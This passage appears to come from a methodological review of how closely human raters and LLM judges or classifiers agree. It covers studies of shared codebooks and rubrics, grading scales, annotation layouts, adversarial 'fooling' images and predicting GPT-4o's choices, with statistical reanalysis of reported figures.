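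The copying made some models look better than they were. Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the tests and scored them separately on questions with and without the dominant pattern. When they trained smaller models only on questions with the pattern, the average score was 55.9 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap, with average scores of 56.4 and 52.4 for smaller models and 54.8 and 53.4 for larger ones. The training and test questions came from the same instructions, so the models did well on the test partly because they were familiar with the samples.

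A person and an LLM judge given the same worked examples could face a similar problem. If every example of a bad answer contains an arithmetic slip, both may look for arithmetic slips and overlook a false premise. Their agreement would then be poor evidence about errors that the examples left out. This is an extrapolation, since Parmar's crowdworkers wrote questions rather than grading answers.

### People with a rubric written by a model

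People wrote the instructions in all these experiments. *RubricBench* includes a small test that comes closer to giving people a model's own instructions, because one of its rubrics came from Gemini. The two annotators' accuracy fell from 92% with human-written rubrics to 61% with Gemini's. Gemini's accuracy in judging the same 100 pairs of answers fell by a very similar amount, from 83% to 54%.

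One of the paper's examples shows how a rubric can reverse a judgment. A user requests fetishistic content about a real celebrity. The human-written rubric requires a refusal, while the model-generated rubric checks whether the answer supplies the requested details. Anyone who follows the second rubric has to prefer the answer that complies, whatever their own opinion of it.

The accuracy figures can't establish whether Gemini's rubrics pulled the annotators towards Gemini's mistakes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two annotators are one person. With the human-written rubrics, the person makes 8 mistakes on 100 pairs and Gemini makes 17, so they agree on at least 75 pairs even if they never make a mistake on the same one. With Gemini's rubrics, the person makes 39 mistakes and Gemini makes 46. They agree on only 15 pairs if none of these mistakes coincide, and on 93 if as many as possible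 do, because each pair has only two possible answers and raters who are both wrong have chosen the same one.

Human–model agreement could have risen or fallen sharply when the rubrics got worse. If the mistakes were independent, agreement would have been about 51%, close to chance. Comparing the labels pair by pair would show which happened.

The accuracy figures also measure agreement with people, because a rater's choice counts as correct when it matches the human preference originally recorded for that pair. That is a reasonable standard for a system meant to serve people, but some of the advantage of the human-written rubrics may come from people sharing a view of what makes a good answer.

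## Experiments that give people and models the same text

In six studies published between 2023 and 2026, researchers ran parts of the ideal experiment, but no team gave the model's prompt to only some of the people. Most teams gave people and models the same or nearly the same text and measured how closely the two agreed.

### One codebook for coders and models

The codebooks in Nakamura and colleagues' study began as prompts for a model. For each of 14 published political science studies, the team picked one concept and drew 100 texts at random from the material the study had analysed. The material included UN speeches on climate change, medieval advice to rulers, and campaign messages from a laboratory election. The team gave each study's article to GPT-5.5 and had it draft a prompt for a language model to classify the texts. The definition and each rule in the prompt could have at most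 ten words. The researchers checked every part of the prompt against the article before anyone used it.

The human coders worked from the same text as the models, although some of its wording makes little sense for a person. The team's later, longer codebooks begin "Your role is an human classifier of textual topics" and end with directions to think step by step and to answer only "Yes" or "No".

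Agreement among the three coders depended heavily on the concept. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric, where they agreed no more than chance would predict. Nakamura and colleagues split the tasks into two groups of seven, above and below an alpha of 0.4.

| Tasks | Average alpha among coders | Alpha between models and coders, without Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
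| Higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Mistral-7B, the oldest of the 13 models, did worse than the others. The other 12 agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and slightly better on the harder tasks. This can happen when a model is more consistent than the people. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each coder gives the correct one under the codebook on 80% of texts and makes mistakes independently. Two coders will then agree on 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 68% of texts, while a model that always gives the correct label will agree with each of them on 80%. Human–human agreement is therefore a useful benchmark for a model, but not an upper limit.

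The models also had trouble with the same texts as the coders. The team set aside each of the three coders in turn, checked whether the other two agreed about a text, and compared each model's label with the third coder's. The models matched the third coder on 89% of texts in the first group of tasks and 81% in the second when the other two agreed, but on 66% and 65% when they disagreed.

With only two possible labels, when two of the three coders disagree, the third must agree with one of them and form a majority. So the models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of the texts that divided the coders. A randomly chosen coder from the three does so exactly two-thirds of the time. A fourth coder would probably do so less often, because their own label wouldn't count toward the majority. On contested texts, the average model therefore behaved much like another coder.

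The models also disagreed with one another more often on texts that the coders disagreed on. Two models picked at random gave different labels about 24% or 25% of the time on those texts, compared with about 8% of the time when the coders were unanimous. This is one reason Nakamura and colleagues doubt that a human label should automatically overrule a model's.

These results fit the idea that definite criteria make raters agree, but they don't show how well the coders would have agreed without the codebook, because every coder had it. The coders also knew more than the codebooks contained, because they had read each article in full to prepare the codebooks.

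### Crowdworkers with the same codebook

People given the model's text may not apply it. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowdworkers in the United States and randomly assigned each to one codebook. Each labelled 20 texts, ten on which the 13 models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. For two of the tasks, on climate security and fiscal policy, five political scientists who specialised in the topics labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. The table shows the share of identical labels on those two tasks.

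| Raters compared | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two coders | 93% | 60% |
| A coder and a model | 96% | 58% |
| Two crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |
| A crowdworker and a coder | 66% | 51% |
| A crowdworker and a model | 68% | 57% |

On the easier texts, the specialists and the coders agreed almost every time. Two crowdworkers agreed with each other on only 60%, when random guessing between two labels would give about 50%. Crowdworkers matched the coders and the models more often on the easier texts than on the harder ones, but still in only about two-thirds of comparisons, so many crowdworkers were probably not applying the codebook carefully. Across the 14 tasks, crowdworkers also agreed with the coders less than the models did.

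Nakamura and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that crowdworkers have less incentive to pay attention. The terse rules may also have contributed. Röttger and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on 94% of comparisons when they had full written criteria for hate speech, so people recruited online can apply a detailed text consistently. Whatever the cause, a researcher who validated a model against these crowdworkers would have found poor human–model agreement, mostly because of problems with the human labels.

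### What the clearer codebook changed

The strongest evidence that the instructions themselves matter comes from a task that Nakamura and colleagues ran twice. Raters read records of American officials' advice during Cold War crises and decided whether each was mainly about an adversary's politics or its military. A clearer codebook raised alpha among the human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64 and also raised their agreement with most of the recent models.

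However, the three coders were the paper's authors, who hypothesized that agreement would rise, and one of them wrote the new codebook. They labelled the same 100 texts both times, and nobody relabelled the texts with the old codebook to show how much practice alone would have raised agreement. If the coder who wrote the new codebook had looked at the first round's disagreements, the new rules may fit these texts better than they would fit new ones.

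A coder who remembered a first-round label and repeated it would have preserved the old disagreements, so memory should have kept alpha down. Practice is harder to rule out, since all three coders could have become better at recognising political content.

Two checks make the result more convincing. The first compares the three authors' labels with those from the original study of these texts, whose annotators had never seen the new codebook. After the revision, the authors disagreed with the original labels about as often as they disagreed with one another. If they had just settled on an interpretation only they shared, they should have agreed more with one another than with the original annotators.

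As a second check, Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned some crowdworkers to the original codebook for this task and others to the clearer one. They report that the clearer one improved the crowdworkers' coding as well. These workers had neither written the codebook nor labelled the texts before. The groups must have been small, since 165 people divided among 15 codebooks averages 11 each. Because the models had used both codebooks, the experiment compares a vague model prompt with a clear one, and can't show whether people judge differently with a model's prompt than with guidelines written for people.

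Three further tasks provide some evidence on that point. In these tasks, the authors and the 13 models used detailed codebooks from earlier research. For two of them, the earlier researchers had written the codebooks for human coders, and Nakamura and colleagues changed little except the answer format.

One task was to decide whether sentences from British party manifestos concerned economic policy, social policy or neither. Alpha was 0.51 among the three authors and 0.45 among the six original coders. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each had an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders. The other task was to find nostalgic rhetoric in manifestos. Alpha was 0.55 among the authors and 0.56 among the original coders. GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with the original coders, and Google's Gemma 3-27B reached 0.57.

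When people and models share a text written for people, they can agree with each other about as well as people agree among themselves. Nakamura and colleagues also find that assigning a role adds little to agreement once the classification rules are clear. These results suggest that clear criteria matter more than phrases specific to model prompts. The comparison is indirect because the human-written codebooks covered different concepts from the machine-drafted ones.

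For the third task, people and models had the same text, a codebook that an earlier team had already adapted for models. Three authors carefully sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, such as riot or assassination. Their average alpha with the original human labels was 0.46, compared with 0.64 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. Human raters who are given the model's prompt therefore may not set the standard that the model has to reach.

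### Matched and mismatched definitions

Crowdworkers and models both used each of the two codebooks in the Cold War task, so their labels could also be compared when they used the same codebook and when they used different ones. But one codebook was clearer, so the comparison would have to separate any benefit of matching from the benefit of clarity.

An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the four-way design. It used 320 short arguments from online debates. Three experts in computational argumentation had already rated each one as low, medium or high on 15 qualities, including clarity, emotional appeal and overall quality. The team then recruited 108 undergraduates to rate the same arguments with simpler definitions. For example, where the experts' guidelines gave a technical account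 of when a premise is acceptable, the students read "The reasons are individually believable: they could be true."

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 rated the arguments with the experts' definitions and again with the students'. For each model, this made four combinations of the definitions given to people and those given to the model.

GPT-3.5 agreed more with the experts when it had the experts' definitions and tended to agree more with the students when it had the students'. It also gave high ratings more often with the students' definitions, much as the students gave them more often than the experts did. Matching instructions should produce this pattern, but PaLM 2 tended to agree more with the experts whichever definitions it had. Its ratings under the two sets of definitions agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.77.

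Even GPT-3.5's result is weak evidence that reading the same words made people and the model rate more alike. The two groups of people differed in training as well as in guidelines, and people weren't randomly assigned to them. The experts might have rated arguments the same way whatever their instructions. If technical definitions make a model rate more like experts and plain ones make it rate more like non-experts, the same pattern would appear even if none of the people had read their guidelines. Giving each set of definitions to half the students would have separated the effect of the text from the effect of expertise.

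The comparison is also limited because the researchers measured human–model agreement only on arguments that all three people in a group had rated the same. For overall quality, this left 134 arguments for the experts and 130 for the students. These were probably the easier arguments, and the two sets may not have overlapped much, so GPT-3.5 may have agreed better with one group partly because the groups found different arguments easy.

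Agreement among the students was 0.37 across all 15 qualities, almost as high as the experts' 0.40. But 163 of the arguments had more than three student ratings, and for these the researchers kept the three that agreed best. This raised the students' figure, so it is weaker evidence that simpler wording makes up for a lack of training. Agreement between students and experts was only 0.25.

### The same prompt on three grading scales

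So far the raters have mostly chosen between a few labels. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people and models give scores instead. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items from six standard tests on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The students used the scales in random order, with about a week or more between sessions on the same material.

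The students got the models' prompts without the opening line, which told the model that it was an expert in the task. The students' version kept the request to reply with a single number and no explanation.

Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree on every item's score. It falls when raters rank the items differently, and also when one rater scores consistently higher than another. The correlation between the students' average scores and the models' was 0.853 on the scale to 5, 0.805 on the scale to 10 and 0.840 on the scale to 100.

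Agreement was highest on the shortest scale, but the differences are small for a panel of 12, and Li and colleagues note that the best scale can depend on the material. Much of the dip on the scale to 10 came from the six men, whose agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on the shortest scale to 0.751, compared with a fall from 0.831 to 0.805 among the six women. The choice of model made a much larger difference than the choice of scale. With the same prompt on the scale to 5, agreement with the students was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral-7B.

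Students and models always changed scale together, so the experiment doesn't test whether sharing response options makes them agree more. Testing that would require some students to use one scale while the models used another. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of having fewer options, because a rater who can write decimals such as 3.7 still has many possible scores on a scale to 5.

Its more informative result is how much the agreement varied with the material. The table gives figures for the scale that goes up to 5. The first column estimates how closely a second panel of similar students would match the first panel's average scores, and the second column gives the same estimate for models. The third compares the students' average scores with the models', and the last gives the average distance between them as a share of the scale.

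| Material | Among students | Among models | Between students and models | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 | 10.2% |
| Toxicity of a text | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 | 13.0% |
| Responses to moral dilemmas | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 | 9.5% |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 | 15.7% |
| Summaries of articles | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 | 10.0% |
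| Chatbot answers | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 | 8.5% |

The apparent failures of shared instructions in the last three rows differ from one another. For chatbot answers, students and models had the lowest intraclass correlation of the six but also the smallest average gap between their scores, probably because most of the answers were of similar quality. The intraclass correlation compares disagreements with the differences between items, so even small disagreements lower it when the items hardly differ. The same may apply to the summaries.

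Truthfulness is a clearer case. The students agreed well with one another, as did the models, but the gap between the two groups was the widest in the table. The questions, such as what lies underneath Denver's airport, come from a test built around common misconceptions. The prompt listed criteria for scoring an answer but didn't supply the correct one, so it couldn't make up for differences in what the raters knew. A student who believed a popular myth and a model that had learned the facts could follow the same criteria and give very different scores. The reverse could also happen, so the scores alone don't show which group was right. Li and colleagues also suggest that such answers are hard to score without reference information.

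### Low correlations on easy items

A lack of variation also explains the most striking figure in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026). Entity alignment is the task of deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. This can be harder than it sounds. For example, the two entries in one pair have the same title and director, but one is the film *The Fast and the Furious* and the other is the whole series.

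Ravideshik and Kejriwal used language models to judge the decisions of alignment systems, and tried three prompts. The first sets out eight steps of reasoning and forbids outside knowledge, even if the rater recognises the entry. The second is a short request for a score. With both, the rater sees the alignment system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and judges how well the evidence supports it. With the third, the rater does not see the decision and judges how likely the two entries are to refer to the same thing. None of the prompts includes a language model judge's score.

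The two researchers scored 102 pairs themselves under all three prompts, without seeing each other's scores. They agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.90. Kappa between their average scores and the models' was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7. The two raters wrote the study, so they probably understood the prompts better than an outsider would. Still, the results are evidence that people and models can give similar scores with a long and unusual prompt as well as with a short one.

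When the prompts revealed the system's decision, however, the rank correlation between human and model scores was only 0.23 to 0.41 for entries that really matched, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for entries that didn't. Ravideshik and Kejriwal point out that the human scores for matching entries barely varied, averaging 9.8 out of 10. With nearly every pair at the top of the scale, there was hardly any order for the models to reproduce, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that people and models read the prompts differently.

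The displayed decision could also anchor the scores of both people and models. The researchers tested this on the models by reversing the decision and leaving everything else unchanged. With the eight-step prompt, scores moved by more than two points on 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the model and the data. The shift alone isn't evidence of bias, because reversing a justified decision makes it unjustified, and a good judge's score should then change a great deal. The two human raters never scored reversed decisions, so their agreement with the models could include some shared deference to the alignment system, and the study doesn't measure how much.

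### Similar definitions in different layouts

People and models can also respond differently to the layout of instructions, even when they share definitions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested how layout affects people. They randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to five layouts for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same tutorial, including definitions and examples. Three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets in each layout.

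| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

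People who saw both categories on one screen used each label least often. Kern and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which the study can't separate: people may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the categories together may have made them dwell on the difference.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same tweets. Their prompts repeated the tutorial's definition of hate speech and at least two of its sample tweets. The 12 prompt layouts varied in whether the model gave both labels in one reply, and in which order; whether it received one tweet or six at a time; and whether it had to state its confidence.

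Reiter and colleagues report that the share of tweets with a given label varied more across the layouts given to models than across those given to people. The standard deviation was 5.60 to 5.72 percentage points for models and 2.70 to 3.31 for people.

The comparison is uneven because some of the models' layouts included a question about confidence, which the crowdworkers were never asked. When Reiter and colleagues exclude those layouts, the models' figures fall to 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 for people. But three of the six remaining layouts presented tweets in batches of six, which the crowdworkers never saw either. Of all the layout changes, batching had the largest average effect on offensive language, lowering the models' share by 5.9 points. Some of the models' extra sensitivity may therefore come from the choice of layouts.

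The difference in direction between people and models is harder to explain away. Putting both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. Question order also seems to have had opposite effects. When people judged the categories on two screens, the share of tweets they labelled as hate speech was 1.4 points lower if offensive language came first. When the models gave both labels in one reply, that share was about 3 points higher if offensive language came first.

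The response format may account for part of this. Both people and models were asked the two questions together, but people could save effort on the single screen by ticking one box and leaving the other empty, while the models had to return an explicit label for each category. Researchers could test this explanation by requiring people to answer yes or no for each category on the single screen.

People and models also differed in how often they used the labels. When the models were shown one tweet and one category at a time and weren't asked how confident they were, they labelled about 79% of tweets as offensive on average, far more than people did in any layout. For hate speech, the models' average was about 32%, within the range of the human figures. But the models differed widely. Across all layouts, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

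People and models picked similar numbers of tweets, but not always the same ones. The median kappa between a model's labels and the human majority was 0.54, compared with 0.76 between one model's labels in two different layouts and 0.91 when the same model repeated a single layout. The human majority also varied with the layout. Kern and colleagues found that, for hate speech, the majority labels from any two of their layouts agreed at an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60, even though everyone had read the same tutorial. A model that agrees with such labels at 0.54 may therefore match them about as well as another group of people would.

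The models didn't all react to layouts in the same way either. Batching raised the share of tweets that three of the seven models labelled as hate speech, and lowered it for the other four. Reiter and colleagues conclude that trying out instructions on people can expose problems with a concept or its wording, but can't predict how a particular model will respond to a particular layout.

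## Experiments that give people an image classifier's task

People given a model's prompt may try to guess the model's answer. If guessing makes them judge like the model, they should agree with it most when researchers openly ask them to guess. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the answers of image classifiers, programs that give each picture a label from a fixed list.

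AlexNet, the classifier in the first experiments, chooses among 1,000 labels. It takes no instructions, so the experiments could give people its task and some of its labels, but not a prompt or rubric. They therefore can't test the effect of criteria, but they help separate the effect of framing from that of response options.

The pictures were "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless to most people but that a classifier gives a familiar label, usually with over 99% confidence. For example, AlexNet labels one round golden blob a bagel. The computer scientists who made the images had called some of them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

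Zhou and Firestone told 200 online participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. For each of 48 fooling images, participants guessed which of two labels the machine had given. One was AlexNet's label and the other was a random label from the remaining images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

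### The same labels with and without the machine

Two further experiments used the same images but showed all 48 labels at once. One group had to "think like a machine" and predict AlexNet's label. Another group heard nothing about a machine and simply answered "What is this?" by picking a label. The last three rows of the table come from a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

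| Measure | Predict the machine's label | "What is this?" |
|---|---|---|
| People who agreed with AlexNet above chance | 88% | 90% |
| Images with above-chance agreement | 79% | 81% |
| Average share of images on which a person matched AlexNet | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Average rank of AlexNet's label among people's choices | 9th | 10th |
| Images for which AlexNet's label was people's top choice | 25% | 21% |

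Telling people to think like a machine made almost no difference on any of these measures. The two groups took part in separate experiments, and Zhou and Firestone don't report randomly assigning people to them, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. But the results don't suggest that people had a separate way of judging like a machine that they used only when asked.

The 88% and 90% are the shares of people who counted as matching AlexNet more often than chance. A person guessing at random would match it on one image in 48 on average, so anyone who matched it on two or more was counted. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have passed this test. None of the 335 people in the two groups matched AlexNet on half of the images or more.

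Both groups could see the list of labels, which probably helped them a great deal. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could have named what AlexNet "saw" without some idea of the options. A third group who had to type their own answers would have shown how much of the agreement depended on the list.

### How far the alternatives determine agreement

Dujmović and colleagues tested how the choice of labels affects people's answers. They showed 200 people ten of the 48 images with four labels for each, one of which was always AlexNet's. For half of the people, the other three labels came at random from the original 48. For the other half, the researchers picked labels from AlexNet's full list that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, one image contains a glowing orange curve, and AlexNet labels it a volcano. The second group's other options for that image were a lighter,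 a missile and a table lamp.

People matched AlexNet on 49.8% of images when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were lookalikes. Guessing would give 25%. AlexNet had been over 99% confident in its labels when choosing among all 1,000 options, including the lookalikes.

The table lists these results beside the earlier ones. The last column corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, using the agreement expected from random guessing.

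| Labels on offer | Agreement with AlexNet | Guessing | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 0.48 |
| AlexNet's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% | 0.23 |
| AlexNet's label and three random ones | 49.8% | 25% | 0.33 |
| AlexNet's label and three lookalikes | 28.5% | 25% | 0.05 |
| All 48 labels, predicting the machine | 10.1% | 2.1% | 0.08 |
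| All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 0.08 |

Even after the correction, agreement depends on which alternatives people are offered. With four labels in both cases, corrected agreement was 0.33 for one set of labels and 0.05 for the other. A formula can account for the number of options, but not for whether people would have chosen a missing option over the model's answer.

People could match AlexNet fairly often just by ruling out labels that obviously don't fit. Suppose a person rules out 48% of randomly chosen alternatives, never rules out AlexNet's label, and guesses among the rest. That person would match AlexNet 74% of the time with two labels, about 46% with four and about 4% with 48. The real figures were 74%, 50% and 10%, so elimination could account for much of the agreement when the list was short.

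With 48 labels, people did better than this simple model predicts. Dujmović and colleagues found that much of the agreement came from a minority of images, including one that clearly looks like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

In another of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people saw eight images resembling television static and picked the one that best matched a label, such as "robin". They became more accurate over the eight trials, and Zhou and Firestone suggest that familiarity with such images helps. Elimination may also explain the improvement, because all eight images stayed available throughout and people could have set aside those they had already matched.

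The choice of images also mattered. In an earlier conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) gave everyone the same ten labels, picked to have no obvious features in common. Agreement with the classifier ranged from 5% on one image to 59% on another. In the 2020 paper, 100 people first chose the best and worst of five fooling images for each of ten labels. A new group agreed with the classifier well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, although the classifier was equally confident about both.

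### The original authors' reply

Firestone was one of the reviewers of the critique by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal *eLife*, which published the reviews and replies. He mainly objected that they had misunderstood the claim. He and Zhou had wanted to test whether the images were "totally unrecognizable", and people only had to do better than chance to show that they weren't. He compared this to testing whether a diet is totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet has some effect, even if nobody loses much.

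He also objected to the lookalike labels, because the researchers had picked alternatives that seemed to fit the images and then found that other people agreed. He and Zhou had never claimed that people would rank AlexNet's label first out of 1,000. In their own experiment with AlexNet's second choice, they had already found that closer alternatives reduce agreement. Even with the lookalikes, agreement stayed slightly above chance.

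Dujmović and colleagues answered that the original paper had claimed more than this. It described "surprisingly universal agreement" and concluded that people could appreciate "deeper features" of the images. They also doubted that AlexNet's second choice was a demanding alternative. When a classifier is over 99% confident in one label, its second choice may not be the one people find most tempting.

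Firestone is right that above-chance agreement is enough to refute the claim that the images mean nothing to people, and that the 28.5% isn't an estimate of typical agreement, because the alternatives were chosen to be difficult. But the 74% isn't typical either, because random alternatives are unusually easy. To measure how closely people judge like a model, an experiment needs to report the average agreement and include the answers people find tempting among the choices.

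After the reviews, Dujmović and colleagues added an experiment with 20 images that at least nine of ten classifiers had labelled the same way. Twenty people suggested labels for the images, and the researchers used these suggestions to choose alternative labels for things the images resembled. A new group of 100 people then chose the classifiers' label slightly less often than they would have by guessing. Two classifiers agreed more than 90% of the time, and two people agreed more often than a person and a classifier did.

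Later reviewers do not consider the question settled in Zhou and Firestone's favour. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, calls the findings on agreement between people and deep neural networks contradictory and asks for more replications, though he thinks the two classify images in fundamentally different ways. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, think the networks are promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects. They recommend checking whether people and networks make errors on the same images, which is a stricter test than comparing overall accuracy.

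### Predicting a language model's choices

People may have done equally well with and without the machine framing because, when asked to predict AlexNet, they gave the answer they would have given anyway. Zhou and Firestone can't test this because each person did only one of the two tasks. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) had the same people do both, but with a language model instead of a classifier and economic decisions instead of pictures.

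Their 300 American participants first made nine choices for themselves, such as how many tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice GPT-4o made for a human user in the same situations. Before predicting, they read the exact instructions the model had received. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. These are four of the nine results.

| Decision | People's own average | Their average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
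|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number chosen in a game won by guessing two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's. For the bet, people predicted that GPT-4o would be slightly bolder than they were, but it was far more cautious.

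Participants who gave away more tokens also expected GPT-4o to give away more. For every ten additional tokens a participant gave away, they predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give away about 3.5 more. Participants might have been repeating their earlier answers, so He and colleagues added a 200-token version that nobody had played. More generous participants again predicted that the model would be more generous. Participants who used AI more often were not noticeably better at predicting.

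A second group of 300 people predicted other people's choices instead of GPT-4o's. They relied on their own preferences about as much as the first group did, but their average predictions were much more accurate, probably in part because other people's choices were closer to their own.

These results weaken the idea that raters agree with a model because its prompt lets them predict its answers. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had the model's instructions and a reason to predict well, but they still mostly predicted something close to their own choices. If raters given an LLM judge's prompt do the same, trying to imitate the judge will not bring their grades much closer to the judge's.

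However, the instructions said little about how to choose. They told GPT-4o to follow the user's instructions and answer in the required format, but not how generous or cautious to be. A detailed rubric would give people much more guidance. Participants also didn't know which model they were predicting, and He and colleagues had GPT-4o answer without reasoning first. They expect that newer models may come closer to what people imagine.

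Showing raters how a model reaches its answers may help them more than giving them its instructions. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) report that people tend to assume an AI decides as they do. Participants became better at catching a classifier's errors when they saw example images or maps of which parts of a picture influenced its answer. Most grading prompts contain no comparable information about the model acting as judge.

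### From image labels to grades for text

People's low agreement with AlexNet can't be used to predict how well they will agree with an LLM judge. Researchers created fooling images to expose a classifier's mistakes, so they are unlike ordinary essays and chatbot answers. An LLM judge has also learned from human writing and can read a rubric. The effect of the answer choices is more likely to carry over, because it depends on what the raters are allowed to answer.

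Suppose people and a model sort customer complaints into "billing", "delivery" and "other", and agree on nearly all of them. If many of the billing complaints are about refunds for late parcels, adding the label "refunds" could make people and the model disagree. Researchers who take a label list from the model's prompt should therefore ask people which labels are missing before treating agreement as evidence of a shared judgment.

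Numerical grades are less prone to this problem. A scale from 0 to 5 doesn't exclude a rival interpretation the way a list without "refunds" does, and a rater who gives a 3 where the model gives a 4 has nearly agreed with it. This may be one reason Li and colleagues found only small differences between their grading scales. But two raters can still give the same grade for different reasons, for instance when one takes off a point for style and the other for a factual error.

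*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice, where a rater picks one option, with response sets, where the rater picks every option that seems reasonable. Forced choice captures less information when the instructions allow more than one reasonable rating. For example, if a person thinks an answer could reasonably pass or fail and a model finds only a pass reasonable, both may record a pass under forced choice, but their response sets would differ.

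Zhou and Firestone's comparison would also work with a model's grading prompt. Researchers could give everyone the same rubric, then have some people grade the texts and others predict the model's grades. If the predictions look like the ordinary grades, as they did for AlexNet's labels, people are unlikely to be agreeing with the model because they are imitating it.

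## Experiments that change only the model's instructions

Researchers can also keep people's grades as they are and rewrite only the model's prompt. If the model then agrees more with the people, their grades can't have shifted towards the model's, because they finished grading before anyone wrote the new prompt. Shared wording could explain the gain if the rewrite made the prompt more like the text the people read, but not if it made the two texts less alike.

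### Scored essays in the prompt

Huynh and colleagues took human scores from existing datasets and edited only the rubrics given to GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. Some rubrics were holistic, meaning the rater considers all the criteria together and gives one overall score. Others were analytic, with a separate score for each criterion. The school essays had both kinds of score, from different graders.

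Each model was given three versions of the prompt for the analytic scores. The first put all the criteria in one request, and the second used a separate request for each criterion. The third also used separate requests, but added background on how the essays were written and graded, and three sample essays with high, medium and low human scores. The table gives Kendall's tau for word choice in persuasive essays by 13- and 14-year-olds.

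| Version of the prompt | GPT-4o and people | Llama and people | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one request | 0.439 | 0.527 | 0.580 |
| One criterion per request | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.616 |
| One criterion per request, with background and scored essays | 0.554 | 0.507 | 0.639 |

Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain came when the background and sample essays were added. Its agreement with people also rose on the other four criteria for these essays. On two other essay tasks, the same additions raised tau by 0.01 to 0.07.

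The people who scored word choice had used a rubric without sample essays, and the background came from guidelines for the other graders, who gave overall scores. Adding the sample essays and background therefore made GPT-4o's instructions less like those of the word-choice graders, but agreement still rose. It more likely rose because the sample essays came with human scores from the same dataset, which gave GPT-4o examples of how such graders judged. The study can't separate the effect of the samples from that of the background, because the third version added both.

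With the same additions, Llama agreed significantly less with people on word choice but slightly more with GPT-4o. So an edit can increase agreement between two models while reducing one model's agreement with people. The increase in agreement between the models was small, and Huynh and colleagues did not test whether it was significant.

The graders' rubrics came with 10 to 18 sample essays. The models received either the full set, which made their instructions nearly the same as the graders', or only three samples. For overall scores, using the full set instead of three samples raised GPT-4o's tau with people from 0.387 to 0.437 on the persuasive essays but lowered it slightly, from 0.644 to 0.629, on another task. The full set may have helped only on the persuasive essays because their samples explained each score, while those for the other task did not.

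### The same questions in one request or several

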